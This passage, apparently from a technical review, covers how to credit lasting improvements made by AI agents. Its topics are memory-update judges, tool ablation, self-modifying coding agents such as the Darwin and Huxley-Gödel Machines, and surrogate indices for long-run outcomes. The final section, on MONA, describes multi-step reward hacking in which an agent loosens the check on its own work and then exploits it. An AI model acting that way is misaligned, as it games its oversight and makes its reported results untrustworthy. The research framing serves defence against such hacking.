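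Performance fell sharply when the agent trained on LoCoMo had to answer the different questions in LongMemEval. It scored 58.4%, compared with 79.0% for an agent trained on LongMemEval. Many LongMemEval questions concern things the assistant said earlier or facts that have since changed, and the LoCoMo note format had no proper place for either. Redesigning the format raised the score to 71.2% without further training, but the researchers needed a sample of LongMemEval questions to redesign it.

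The choice of test tasks also matters because the same skill can help on some tasks and hurt on others, as the skill-masking experiments found. Wang and colleagues report that over 90% of one model's 103 skills varied in effect by more than 0.40 between tasks, although noise in the estimates could easily produce such a spread. Better evidence is that success rose by 7.5 points when they hid skills predicted to hurt on the task at hand, and fell when they hid the ones predicted to help.

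### Judging the update instead

Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, do not wait for later questions to judge each change. Their agent reads text in chunks and can write, revise or remove entries. A separate model then compares the memory before and after each update. It checks whether the agent kept the important new information, preserved what was already correct and added nothing unsupported. The total reward is

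R = R_task + R_act + 0.1 · R_ver + 0.05 · R_eff + 0.1 · R_type

R_task is the score on questions asked after the last chunk, R_act checks that the editing commands run, and R_ver is the judge's score. R_eff rewards a short memory, and R_type rewards specific content.

The judge's score has a small weight, but training also uses it to rank different attempts at the same update. On held-out tasks, the full system averaged 66.3, compared with 60.3 when the judge's scores served only as a reward and 58.7 without them. TRUSTMEM also had the lowest rates of omitted, corrupted and invented information among the systems tested. A model measured those errors using nearly the same criteria as the training judge, so this result is less independent than the scores on later questions.

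A judge can assess every update immediately, including those that no later question tests, and can catch a false note before it does harm. But it has to predict what will matter later. An accurate note of the fax number could pass, and only the task score, which covers the whole memory, reflects whether the notes were useful. Deletion tests measure use directly but cover few decisions, about 15% in the LoCoMo experiment. The two approaches could be combined, with the judge screening for accuracy and deletion tests checking the entries that later tasks cite. The published results don't show which is better alone, because the two papers use different tasks and scoring.

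### Tools, documents and workflows

Removing a tool can take away several things at once. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, studied an agent that answers questions by querying a database. One of its tools translated structured requests into database queries, and the agent could see the real table and column names only in that tool's output. On one set of 197 tasks, removing the tool lowered success from 64.8% to 58.2%, a drop that chance could explain. When the researchers replaced the tool with a simple lookup that supplied the names but wrote no queries, success rose to 83.1%. Access to the names therefore raised success by about 25 points, while the translator lowered it by about 18.

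On another set of tasks, they replaced all the names with meaningless codes so that the agent could not guess them. Removing the tool then cut success from 79.0% to 22.2%, but this drop does not show that the tool was indispensable, because the lookup scored 87.4%.

The result of a removal therefore depends on what replaces the item. If a developer deleted the repaired import script outright, every import would fail and the repair would get credit for the whole import process. The right test is to restore the old script. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests comparing a note that summarises an earlier attempt with the raw record of that attempt, since useful text copied from the record might have helped as much as the lesson.

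One repetition is also rarely enough. In the database experiments, about a fifth of the tasks changed outcome between identical runs, and the import repair saves only 2 minutes on a job whose duration varies by 10 minutes. A developer could show that the repair works in a single run by building the equivalent of a probe question, such as a file that only the repaired script can load. Estimating how many of the next 50 files have the fault would still require records of real use.

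The shortcut for unread entries needs a complete record of how an item can affect later work. A script that never runs probably qualifies, but an instruction file that agents read in every session does not. A new workflow can also affect tasks that don't mention it, for instance by keeping a reviewer busy. To repeat a task fairly, agents also have to start from the same state, so tasks that send emails or make payments need a copy of the company's systems.

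Even a sound result holds only for the system the developer tested. A search tool may help only because another component shortens its output, so removing that component would change the tool's value. *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with such changes by repeating the tests during training. It removes one skill at a time, measures how much performance drops on the tasks that use that skill, and averages the result with earlier ones, so a skill can lose credit once the agent no longer needs it.

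## Judging a self-modifying agent by its successors

Some agents improve by editing their own code. Such an edit affects how the agent does later tasks and how it makes every later edit. A test that removes the edit and repeats the tasks measures only the first effect, so it will show no benefit from an edit that makes the agent much better at improving itself but no better at the tasks.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that develops coding agents in this way. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected payoff. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical agent, so their system tests each new version on coding problems instead.

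The first version is a language model with fixed weights, plus a small Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks a version from its archive. That version studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the resulting child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

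A version's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of children it already has. The chance never reaches zero, so a weak version can still lead to a strong one. Zhang and colleagues favour high scores because they assume that an agent that is better at coding should also be better at modifying itself, which is a coding task. If that assumption is wrong, the search has the same fault as single-episode reward, because it selects for task success without selecting for the ability to improve.

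### Counting the descendants

The assumption often fails, according to Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Some high-scoring versions had poor descendants, while some lower-scoring ones started lines that went much further. They therefore judge a version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity of version a is

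CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over all versions a′ in the clade of a when the search ends

where U is the share of tasks a version solves. The formula assumes that the search can recognise the best version at the end. The more general definition uses whichever version in the clade the search would select. In both cases, the value depends on the search method and the remaining budget as well as on the version itself.

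Nobody knows this value while the search is running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling test results:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

This is an average, although the definition uses a maximum. The system brings the average closer to the maximum by running more tests on versions that do well, which gives their results more weight.

At each step, the system either runs one test or creates one new version. It creates a version whenever the number of versions is no greater than N⁰·⁶, where N is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 versions after 100 tests and 55 after 800. To choose the parent, it draws a random number for every version,

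draw(a) ~ Beta(τ(1 + passes in the clade), τ(1 + failures in the clade))

and extends the version with the highest draw. This method is called Thompson sampling. The beta distribution centres near the clade's pass rate and narrows as results accumulate, so a clade with few tests sometimes wins by luck and gets explored. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains. It starts at 1 and grows, which makes the choices less random towards the end.

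The system chooses which version to test next with a similar draw, based only on each version's own results. At the end, it returns the version with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, so a version with 45 passes out of 50 ranks above one with two out of two.

### A lower-scoring parent that wins

Suppose a company lets its import agent edit itself and tests each version on 20 imports. Version A has a shortcut for reading common files. Version B has a tool for checking changes to its own code, which does little for imports. Each then produces two children:

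| Version | Own passes | Children's passes | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20, 11 of 20 | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 20, 14 of 20 | 37 of 60 (62%) |

If the draws used only each version's own results, A would beat B about 73% of the time. With the clade results and τ = 1, B beats A about 82% of the time. Once three-quarters of the budget has been used, τ is 4 and B beats A about 97% of the time.

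The system can also choose B's children as parents, and it would usually choose the one with 14 passes over B. The clade estimate therefore matters most when the system decides whether to return to an older version and try a different edit.

The estimate can reflect B's promise only after B has children. Until then, B's clade contains only B, so the estimate equals B's own score of 50%. Whether B is extended despite that score depends here on a lucky draw.

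The estimate also has no baseline. B gets full credit for its children's passes, even if the children's own edits caused them. This does no harm when the system only needs to choose a parent. But to measure what B's edit contributed, a developer would have to compare B's clade with the one B's parent would have produced without the edit, on the same budget.

### How well the estimate predicts

Wang and colleagues checked the estimate after their searches had finished. They took the best success rate among each version's descendants as its actual long-run improvement, then compared this with what each search method had used as guidance. They removed the version's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the clade estimate, so that the estimate did not include the outcome it was meant to predict.

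The comparison included the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that always extends the best version so far. The weighted correlations count each version according to how many tests its prediction used:

| Guidance | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
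| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The clade estimate predicted better in every column, though its lead on SWE-bench is small without the weights. The three methods also produced different trees, which may explain part of the difference. A cleaner test would calculate both predictors on the same tree. An ancestor often shares its best descendant with several later versions, so the tree holds fewer independent observations than versions.

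Each method started from the same agent and could run up to 800 tests on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised success from 40% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, reported without any measure of spread across reruns.

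The saving in computing time was larger. The Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 CPU-hours, 2.38 times the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 517. Both ran the same number of tests, so the difference comes mostly from scheduling. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests and edits different versions of the agent at the same time, starting a new job whenever a processor is free. A search guided by each version's own score could use the same schedule.

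### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing the exact clade metaproductivity is enough to make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their simplified machine holds one parent and one child. It keeps one of them, makes a new child from it, and repeats until the budget runs out. It can never return to an earlier ancestor, so its final agent comes from the clade of the version it keeps. The expected utility of keeping a version is therefore its clade metaproductivity, and the machine should keep the version with the higher value.

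The proof assumes that the payoff depends only on the final agent. This holds for a research project that releases one agent at the end, but a deployed agent does real work while it is changing. If version B handled 100 of the company's imports with a 50% pass rate instead of A's 60%, ten more would fail. Those failures don't affect the payoff in the theorem, however much they cost the company.

Tests must also be repeatable, so their results can't depend on when they take place or what happened before. Researchers achieve this by resetting the environment before every test. In a company, by contrast, file formats change, and the agent's earlier work affects its later tasks. Because every reset undoes changes to the agent's surroundings, such as the import repair, clade metaproductivity can credit only changes to the agent's own code in these tests.

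The theorem also assumes that every edit uses one unit of a known budget, that proofs use none of it, and that the quality of each version is already available to the machine, so it needs no tests. In deployment, some edits cost far more than others, tests cost money, and a company rarely knows how many more edits its agent will make. The theorem applies only to the exact value and does not limit how far the pooled pass rate may be from it. The decision rule could go wrong whenever the two differ.

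### Gains on the tasks that guided the search

A search that keeps the highest-scoring versions will keep some that scored well by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how large this effect could be. Suppose an agent makes 99 edits that change nothing, and the measured scores vary independently. A system that accepts every edit that beats the best score so far will still accept about four of them, and the best score will exceed the first by 2.5 standard deviations on average.

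For an agent with a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, one standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, so the illusory gain would be about 16 points, close to the 16.7 points that the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained on its 60 tasks. The illusory gain was probably much smaller in practice, because some tasks are easy or hard for every version, which makes the scores vary less. Still, this is why gains on the tasks used for selection are weak evidence of improvement.

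Tests on other tasks give better evidence that the gains were partly real. In a larger run of 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, success rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, excluding the tasks the two sets share. It solved 40.1% of the rest, compared with 34.8% for the first version and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent running the same model.

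*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable case. With a different model and 200 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised success on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 77.9%. But on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger projects, the resulting agent scored 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the initial agent. Counting descendants' passes extends the measurement over more generations, but every pass still comes from the same benchmark. If success on that benchmark does not carry over to a company's work, a large and successful clade does not show that the agent has become more useful to the company.

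Chen and colleagues found that many studies don't answer this question. They searched for work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that get better at producing further improvements, and examined 114 studies, of which 90 described their own systems that way. Of these, 60% reported results on tasks that were not used for selection, and 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns. An AI assistant did much of the work of classifying the studies. In a random sample that people also classified, the corresponding figures were 45% and 14%, so the audit probably overstates how much good evidence exists.

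### Better edits instead of better parents

Choosing a good parent helps little if the next edit is poor. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the agent bases each edit on one failed attempt at one task, and the cause of the failure may be peculiar to that task. Liu and colleagues kept the clade sampling but changed the evidence used for edits. For some edits, the agent compares its own attempts at two tasks to look for a recurring fault. For others, it compares its attempt with one by a version from another branch of the tree.

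With the same number of tests and edits, this raised success on the 60 Polyglot tasks from the original method's 77.9% to 93.2%. It also transferred better, with 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Without the comparisons between branches, Polyglot success fell to 74.6%. Better evidence for each edit therefore made a larger difference here than the clade estimate did in the original SWE-bench comparison, although the models and test budgets differed and neither study provides much evidence about variation between reruns.

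A system can also catch a bad edit before testing it. In *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), a forecasting program reads each proposed edit and predicts how the edited agent will do on individual tasks. If the predicted overall score, after a correction for past bias, is below the parent's actual score, the agent gets the forecast and one chance to revise the edit. The system then tests the result regardless of the forecast, so every prediction can be compared with an outcome. Every five generations, the agent also rewrites the forecasting program, and the system adopts the new program only if it predicts later results better than the current one.

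Agents from this system gained 13.25 points on 166 coding tasks held out from the search, compared with 5.42 points for agents from the same search without forecasts. Part of the advantage came from using more tokens per generation. The average of the best score so far was 46% higher with forecasts when both methods ran for the same number of generations, but only 10.9% higher when both had the same token budget.

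The forecasts cover only the next version. In the import example, version B's low score might well trigger a revision, and the agent might then remove the tool that made B's children better. Xie and colleagues leave predicting longer sequences, in which early edits bring little immediate gain, to future work.

### Testing the improver itself

The link between doing tasks well and editing well is weaker outside coding. An agent that learns to review research papers does not necessarily become better at rewriting its own program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore split the program into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both parts. They measure the meta agent by the improvement it produces:

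imp@k = test score of the best task agent among k new versions − test score of the starting task agent

The meta agent stays fixed during this measurement, and separate validation tasks determine which version counts as best. Unlike the clade estimate, the formula subtracts the starting score, so a meta agent gets no credit for being paired with a good task agent.

The researchers first let hyperagents develop on paper review and on designing rewards for simulated robots. From each run, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most. They discounted gains that took more generations, because these are harder to attribute to the ancestor. If the discount factor were 0.9 per generation, a 20-point gain three generations later would count as 14.6 points.

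They then moved the chosen hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Both the transferred hyperagents and the original one started at 0.0 accuracy. After 50 new versions, the transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.630, while the original remained at 0.0. The original task agent failed because it did not put its answers in the required format, so some of the measured improvement may come from learning that format. The transferred programs included a log of how earlier versions had performed and a memory of which edits had worked, both lasting improvements that an agent had made for its successors.

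This first comparison moved the task agent along with the meta agent, so either could have caused the result. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple example. Suppose systems A and B both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If a project uses its early improver on A and its later one on B, the later one will appear better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good. Repeating the project would give the same misleading result, because the early improver would again be used only on A and the later one only on B.

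Clade metaproductivity has the same ambiguity. A version may have strong descendants because it edits well or because its code is easy to improve. A developer who wants to reward better editing has to separate these causes, though this is unnecessary if the goal is to find the best final agent.

A same-start comparison tests whether a later improver is better than an earlier one. The developer makes two identical copies of a system, has each improver work on one copy with the same budget, and tests the results. Chen and colleagues describe one such comparison, in which MetaRSI's original improver added 4.9 points and its updated improver added 7.2. In another, an AI-discovered improver finished at 0.780 and one designed by people at 0.782, a result the researchers called inconclusive.

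Of the 26 studies in the audit that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only four used identical starting points and matched budgets. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run. It does not show that the later improver is better than the earlier one, because the two runs soon reach different versions.

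The audit covered work up to mid-October 2026 and did not count the Hyperagents transfer as a same-start comparison. A version of the Hyperagents paper dated 3 November adds the missing test. Accuracy reached 0.620 when only the meta agent was transferred and 0.100 when only the task agent was, so the meta agent was responsible for nearly all of the gain.

The benefit over a longer run is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 versions, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original hyperagent reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The transferred hyperagents improved faster at first, but the original nearly caught up once it could improve how it edits.

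## Predicting long-run benefit from early measurements

Stopping the last hyperagent comparison early would have overstated the transferred agents' advantage. But late results, such as the times of 50 real imports, can take weeks to collect. Medical researchers and economists have long faced the same delay, and they often use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts an outcome known only much later. In cancer trials, for instance, tumour size can stand in for survival.

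### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely reflects everything that matters later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several, and let past data decide how much each one counts. Their method uses two sets of data. The first is an experiment in which some cases receive the change and others do not, but which has produced only early measurements so far. The second is a set of past records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, without showing who received the change. From the past records, researchers learn to predict the late outcome Y from the early measurements S and any background facts X:

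index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then apply this prediction to every case in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the average index with the change minus the average index without it. If the experiment is randomised and the prediction is a linear regression on the early measurements alone, this becomes

effect = Σ βⱼ × (average Sⱼ with the change − average Sⱼ without it)

where βⱼ is the regression coefficient of measurement j in the past records.

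Suppose a company has several hundred import scripts with the same fault. An agent can repair them fully or apply a quick patch that skips a validation check. Developers try each option on a random group of scripts, leave a third group alone, and record the first five imports on every script. In older records, each extra minute per import at the start predicts 30 extra minutes in total over 50 imports, and each extra manual correction per import predicts another 80 minutes.

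| Change | Early time per import | Early corrections per import | Early time saving × 50 | Saving predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair | 2 minutes less | 0.5 fewer | 100 minutes | 30 × 2 + 80 × 0.5 = 100 minutes |
| Quick patch | 3 minutes less | 0.5 more | 150 minutes | 30 × 3 − 80 × 0.5 = 50 minutes |

The patch looks better on early speed alone, but the repair scores higher on the index because scripts that needed many corrections took up more time later on. Even after subtracting the 20 minutes the repair takes, it is ahead by 80 minutes to 50.

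### Three assumptions

Athey and colleagues prove that the index gives the right average effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfounded assignment.** Chance must decide which cases receive the change, or else the recorded background facts must account for every relevant difference between the groups. This fails if the agent chooses which scripts to repair and prefers those with simple files.
- **Surrogacy.** The early measurements must carry the whole effect of the change on the late outcome. This fails if the repair drops a field that only the year-end report uses, since the first five imports would look faultless.
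- **Comparability.** The early measurements must predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data. This fails if the past records come from a weaker model that lost time on every correction, while the current model handles corrections in seconds.

Developers cannot tell from the two data sets alone whether this assumption fails, because neither contains both the change and the late outcome. They can still work out how much a failure would matter. If the other assumptions hold and the repair's unmeasured effects add or subtract at most 40 minutes, the true saving is within 40 minutes of the predicted 100.

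Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In a randomised trial in Riverside that followed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it for nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated the index from 13,725 people in three other places, without using the late Riverside results. With six quarters of early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index predicted a rise of 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, nearly twice the long-run figure, because the benefit faded.

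The index's accuracy depended on having those six quarters of data. After one quarter, it predicted a rise of only 1.1 points, and the plain early effect of 4.9 was closer to the actual rise. From the third quarter on, the index was more accurate.

Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions because the full GAIN data existed. With six quarters of data, the surrogacy assumption passed, but comparability failed because people with the same early record later worked slightly less in Riverside than elsewhere. The prediction was still close, probably because a gap that affects people inside and outside the programme equally cancels out when researchers compare them. In a new case, the prediction might be less accurate. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data would have been compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

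### Changes that stay in place

Unlike a training course, which ends, a repaired script continues to affect every import. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that the surrogate index can give wrong estimates for such continuing changes. If the past records contain nothing like the new change, the index estimates the effect the change would have if it stopped when the early measurements did.

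The worked example avoids this problem only because its records cover many scripts, some of which are lastingly better than others. If the records covered a single script, its fast weeks would mostly be weeks with easy files, and they would be of little use for predicting later weeks. An index learned from those records would treat the repair like another week of easy files, crediting it with little more than the 10 minutes saved on the first five imports, although the repair saves 100 minutes.

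Tran and colleagues instead use the short experiment to learn how the situation develops from one period to the next while the change is in place, and project that forward. If the repaired script keeps its speed from the first import to the fifth, the method projects the same saving for the fiftieth. This requires a record of everything that affects the next period. The pattern must also continue, and the method could not predict a break in it such as a new file format.

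### When the early sign is wrong

A change can also improve a surrogate, the early measurement, but worsen the late outcome, even when better early measurements are associated with better late outcomes. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced the arrhythmias and was approved, but follow-up trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

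Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain how a streaming service could increase total viewing but lose subscribers. A new feature might greatly increase viewing among subscribers who were never going to leave, and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling.

The same thing could happen with an instruction that an agent writes for later imports. Suppose that, out of 100 files, the instruction makes 80 easy ones import 3 minutes faster and 20 hard ones 2 minutes slower. The average import is then 2 minutes faster, a total saving of 200 minutes. But two of the hard imports now exceed their time limit, and staff spend two hours on each, so the 240 minutes of extra work outweigh the saving. A trial on five random files would include neither of those two about nine times in ten.

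A strong link between the early and late measurements does not prevent the surrogate paradox. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), the paradox remains possible even when improving the surrogate is known to cause better outcomes on average. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the change must improve the surrogate over its whole range and not just on average, and the change must do no harm among cases with the same surrogate value. The import instruction breaks the second condition because it makes the slowest imports even slower.

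Developers can check that condition with early data, but the other two require late outcomes. When late outcomes are missing, developers have to use judgement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that can help. Might the change do harm that bypasses the surrogate? Might some other factor explain why early and late results are correlated? Might the change improve the surrogate in cases other than those where the surrogate affects the late outcome? The answer to the last question is yes for the import instruction.

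### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have the most practice with this problem, because the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year and most last two weeks or less. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from platforms and universities. Most participants thought that early and late effects usually have the same sign, and that published accounts exaggerate reversals because reversals are more interesting.

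The best public evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of each test with results after 63 days. Across 1,098 test versions of the service, the predictions and results agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version was significantly better, significantly worse or neither.

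That figure is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched them 79% of the time. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, including the 14 already observed. The early prediction identified 65% of the versions that were significantly better at 63 days. Of the versions it predicted would be significantly better, 79% were, and none was significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to achieve the same total gain, which is practical when each test takes less than a quarter of the time.

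The size of an effect is less stable than its sign. Sigerson and colleagues cite a notification badge at Pinterest that at first raised daily use by 7% and later by only 2.5%. In the Pandora advertising experiment, by contrast, effects could more than double between two months and a year. Such errors can change whether a lasting improvement counts as worthwhile, because its contribution is its benefit minus the resources spent making it. If a 20-minute repair was expected to save 50 minutes but its benefit shrank as the Pinterest effect did, it would save only 18 minutes, for a net loss of 2.

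The participants named three areas where an effect is more likely to change sign between the short and long run. Some games raise revenue by pressing players to spend, then lose those players. Pricing tests can mislead because of how far ahead customers book. The third area is content quality, which has the best-documented reversals.

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality filters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing the filters against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements had the largest effect. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users, according to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. A company that judged the filters by a month of activity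 would have removed them. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it showed fewer sensational videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

It is still unclear how rare reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues describe systematic evidence as scarce, and companies usually stop testing obviously bad changes early, so those changes are rarely tested for long. Microsoft reported finding no reversals, but it counted only effects that were significant in both directions, which is a strict standard.

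### Why simple surrogates do well

The workshop participants found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, which is the early value of the outcome itself, sometimes multiplied by a fixed factor. For the import repair, this would be the average saving on the first few imports multiplied by the expected number of imports. This surrogate is already part of the outcome it predicts, and it requires estimating at most one number. People can also see why it changed. Participants said that decision-makers stop trusting an elaborate index when nobody can explain its results.

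This is compatible with the GAIN study, where the early effect was nearly twice the long-run effect. The participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision, and the early GAIN effect correctly indicated that the programme worked. But a reward also has to reflect the size of the effect. If it overstates one kind of improvement by a factor of two, the agent will make too many improvements of that kind and too few of others.

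Simple surrogates do badly when the outcome is rare, when the change is radical, or when early gains come at the expense of later ones. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of choosing policies to raise revenue over 18 months. Policies based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy, while those based on a surrogate index did better. The quick patch in the import example is similar because it gains speed by leaving errors for later.

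### Learning from experiments instead of logs

An index can draw on ordinary logs or earlier experiments. The workshop participants preferred experiments, because in logs a third factor can affect both the early measurement and the later outcome. For example, a subscriber with plenty of free time watches more this week and is also less likely to cancel next year, so the logs exaggerate how much extra viewing would reduce cancellations. An agent's logs have the same problem, because a supplier with tidy files has fast imports in both March and June, whether or not anyone has repaired a script.

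Randomised experiments remove this problem. Researchers can compare many of them and check whether the changes that improved the early measurement also improved the late outcome. However, chance can also make the two correlate. Suppose 100 edits to import scripts have no effect. In some experiments, the edited scripts happen to get suppliers with easier files, so their imports look faster both early and late. In others, they get harder files and look slower throughout. Across the 100 experiments, early gains would then seem to predict late gains.

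One remedy is to randomly split each experiment in half and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Chance variation in the two halves is then independent, while real effects appear in both. Bibaut and colleagues use this to learn flexible, non-linear indices from many small experiments, even when a hidden factor such as free time affects both early and late results.

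The main obstacle is getting enough long experiments. A company needs at least as many as there are early measurements in the index, and Sigerson and colleagues found that many platforms have too few. The experiments must also have tested changes similar to the new one. An index learned from tests of notifications can give wrong predictions for changes to a ranking algorithm. The index can also stop predicting long-run benefit once an agent starts optimising for it.

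### Hidden factors and noisy measurements

Companies with logs but few experiments could use the method in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026), which corrects for a hidden factor by using two indirect signs of it. In a study of job training, the hidden factor might be a person's ability and motivation. Test scores from before the training reflect it without affecting anything later, and a survey after the training reflects it without directly affecting later earnings. On data from Job Corps, another training programme, the method's estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. The method still assumes that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurements.

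Noise causes a different error. An agent's logs contain dozens of rough signs of how well a script works, such as retries, error messages and words of output. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that noise in such measurements pulls the estimated effect towards zero. In their simplest model, k equally noisy measurements of one underlying quantity recover the following share of the true effect:

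share = kσ_S² / (kσ_S² + σ_E²)

Here σ_S² is the variance of the underlying quantity and σ_E² is the variance of the noise. If the noise has four times the variance of the quantity, one measurement recovers 20% of the effect, five recover 56% and twenty recover 83%. In simulations, Lal and colleagues did much better with ridge regression, which keeps all the measurements and shrinks their weights, than by picking the few that best predicted the outcome. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but a difficult file would raise retries, error messages and output together, so adding more measurements of that kind would help much less.

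When some late outcomes are already available, developers don't have to rely completely on a surrogate. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) start with an estimate that does not assume surrogacy and adopt a surrogate-based one only if its gain in precision appears to outweigh its bias. To illustrate the risk of relying on a surrogate, they cite aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that won accelerated approval because it reduced plaque in the brain, although two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

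*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. Its method, which Netflix has used, gives more weight to the surrogate when it has predicted well in the past, and more to the main outcome as the experiment grows. The same principle could suit the import repair, whose estimated value would rest mostly on the prediction after five imports and mostly on the measured saving after forty.

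### From platforms to agents

Sigerson and colleagues mention language models only in passing, so applying their findings to agents is an extrapolation. The finding that early and late effects usually share a sign is probably least reliable for the changes that matter here. Tests, documentation and careful error handling resemble Facebook's quality filters, in that removing them makes work look faster at first. The problem has already appeared in agents' code, where Patel and colleagues found that passing the old tests was a poor surrogate for how easy the code would be to change, and that small differences in error handling were a better one.

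The time spent making an improvement is easier to account for. Developers know immediately that the import repair took 20 minutes, so they can subtract that time separately and use the surrogate only to predict the time saved later.

Agents also change faster than people do. A platform can reuse what it learned about its users last year, but a company may replace its agent's model several times a year. Each replacement can change which early measurements predict late outcomes, so an index would need frequent checks against those outcomes. Sample size is another difference. A platform can detect small effects because it has millions of users, but a single script may have only 50 imports left, so an index for agents would have to pool many scripts, as the worked example does.

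Unlike a platform, which has to wait two years to observe two years of user behavior, agent developers can often copy the company's systems and run the later tasks straight away. Fifty half-hour imports, run one after another, take about a day. Developers can then measure much of the late outcome directly and collect the long experiments that platforms lack. They would still need surrogates for whatever the copy leaves out, such as next year's file formats or whether staff stop checking the imports once errors become rare.

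## Rewarding predicted usefulness instead of observed outcomes

A developer could measure fairly well what the repair saved by running the 50 later imports on a copy of the company's systems. But if the agent's reward depends on that measurement, the agent gains from anything that makes the imports look faster, even if they aren't. Some researchers therefore propose rewarding an action immediately, based on how useful an overseer (a person or another model) expects it to be, and ignoring what happens later. This is called non-myopic approval because the overseer looks ahead, although the training itself is short-sighted, or myopic.

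Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the idea at Google DeepMind as *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They were worried about reward hacking that takes several steps, such as an agent loosening the check on its work and then exploiting the loose check for more reward. Each step may look harmless alone, and developers can only patch hacks that someone has noticed.

### Two objectives

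In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

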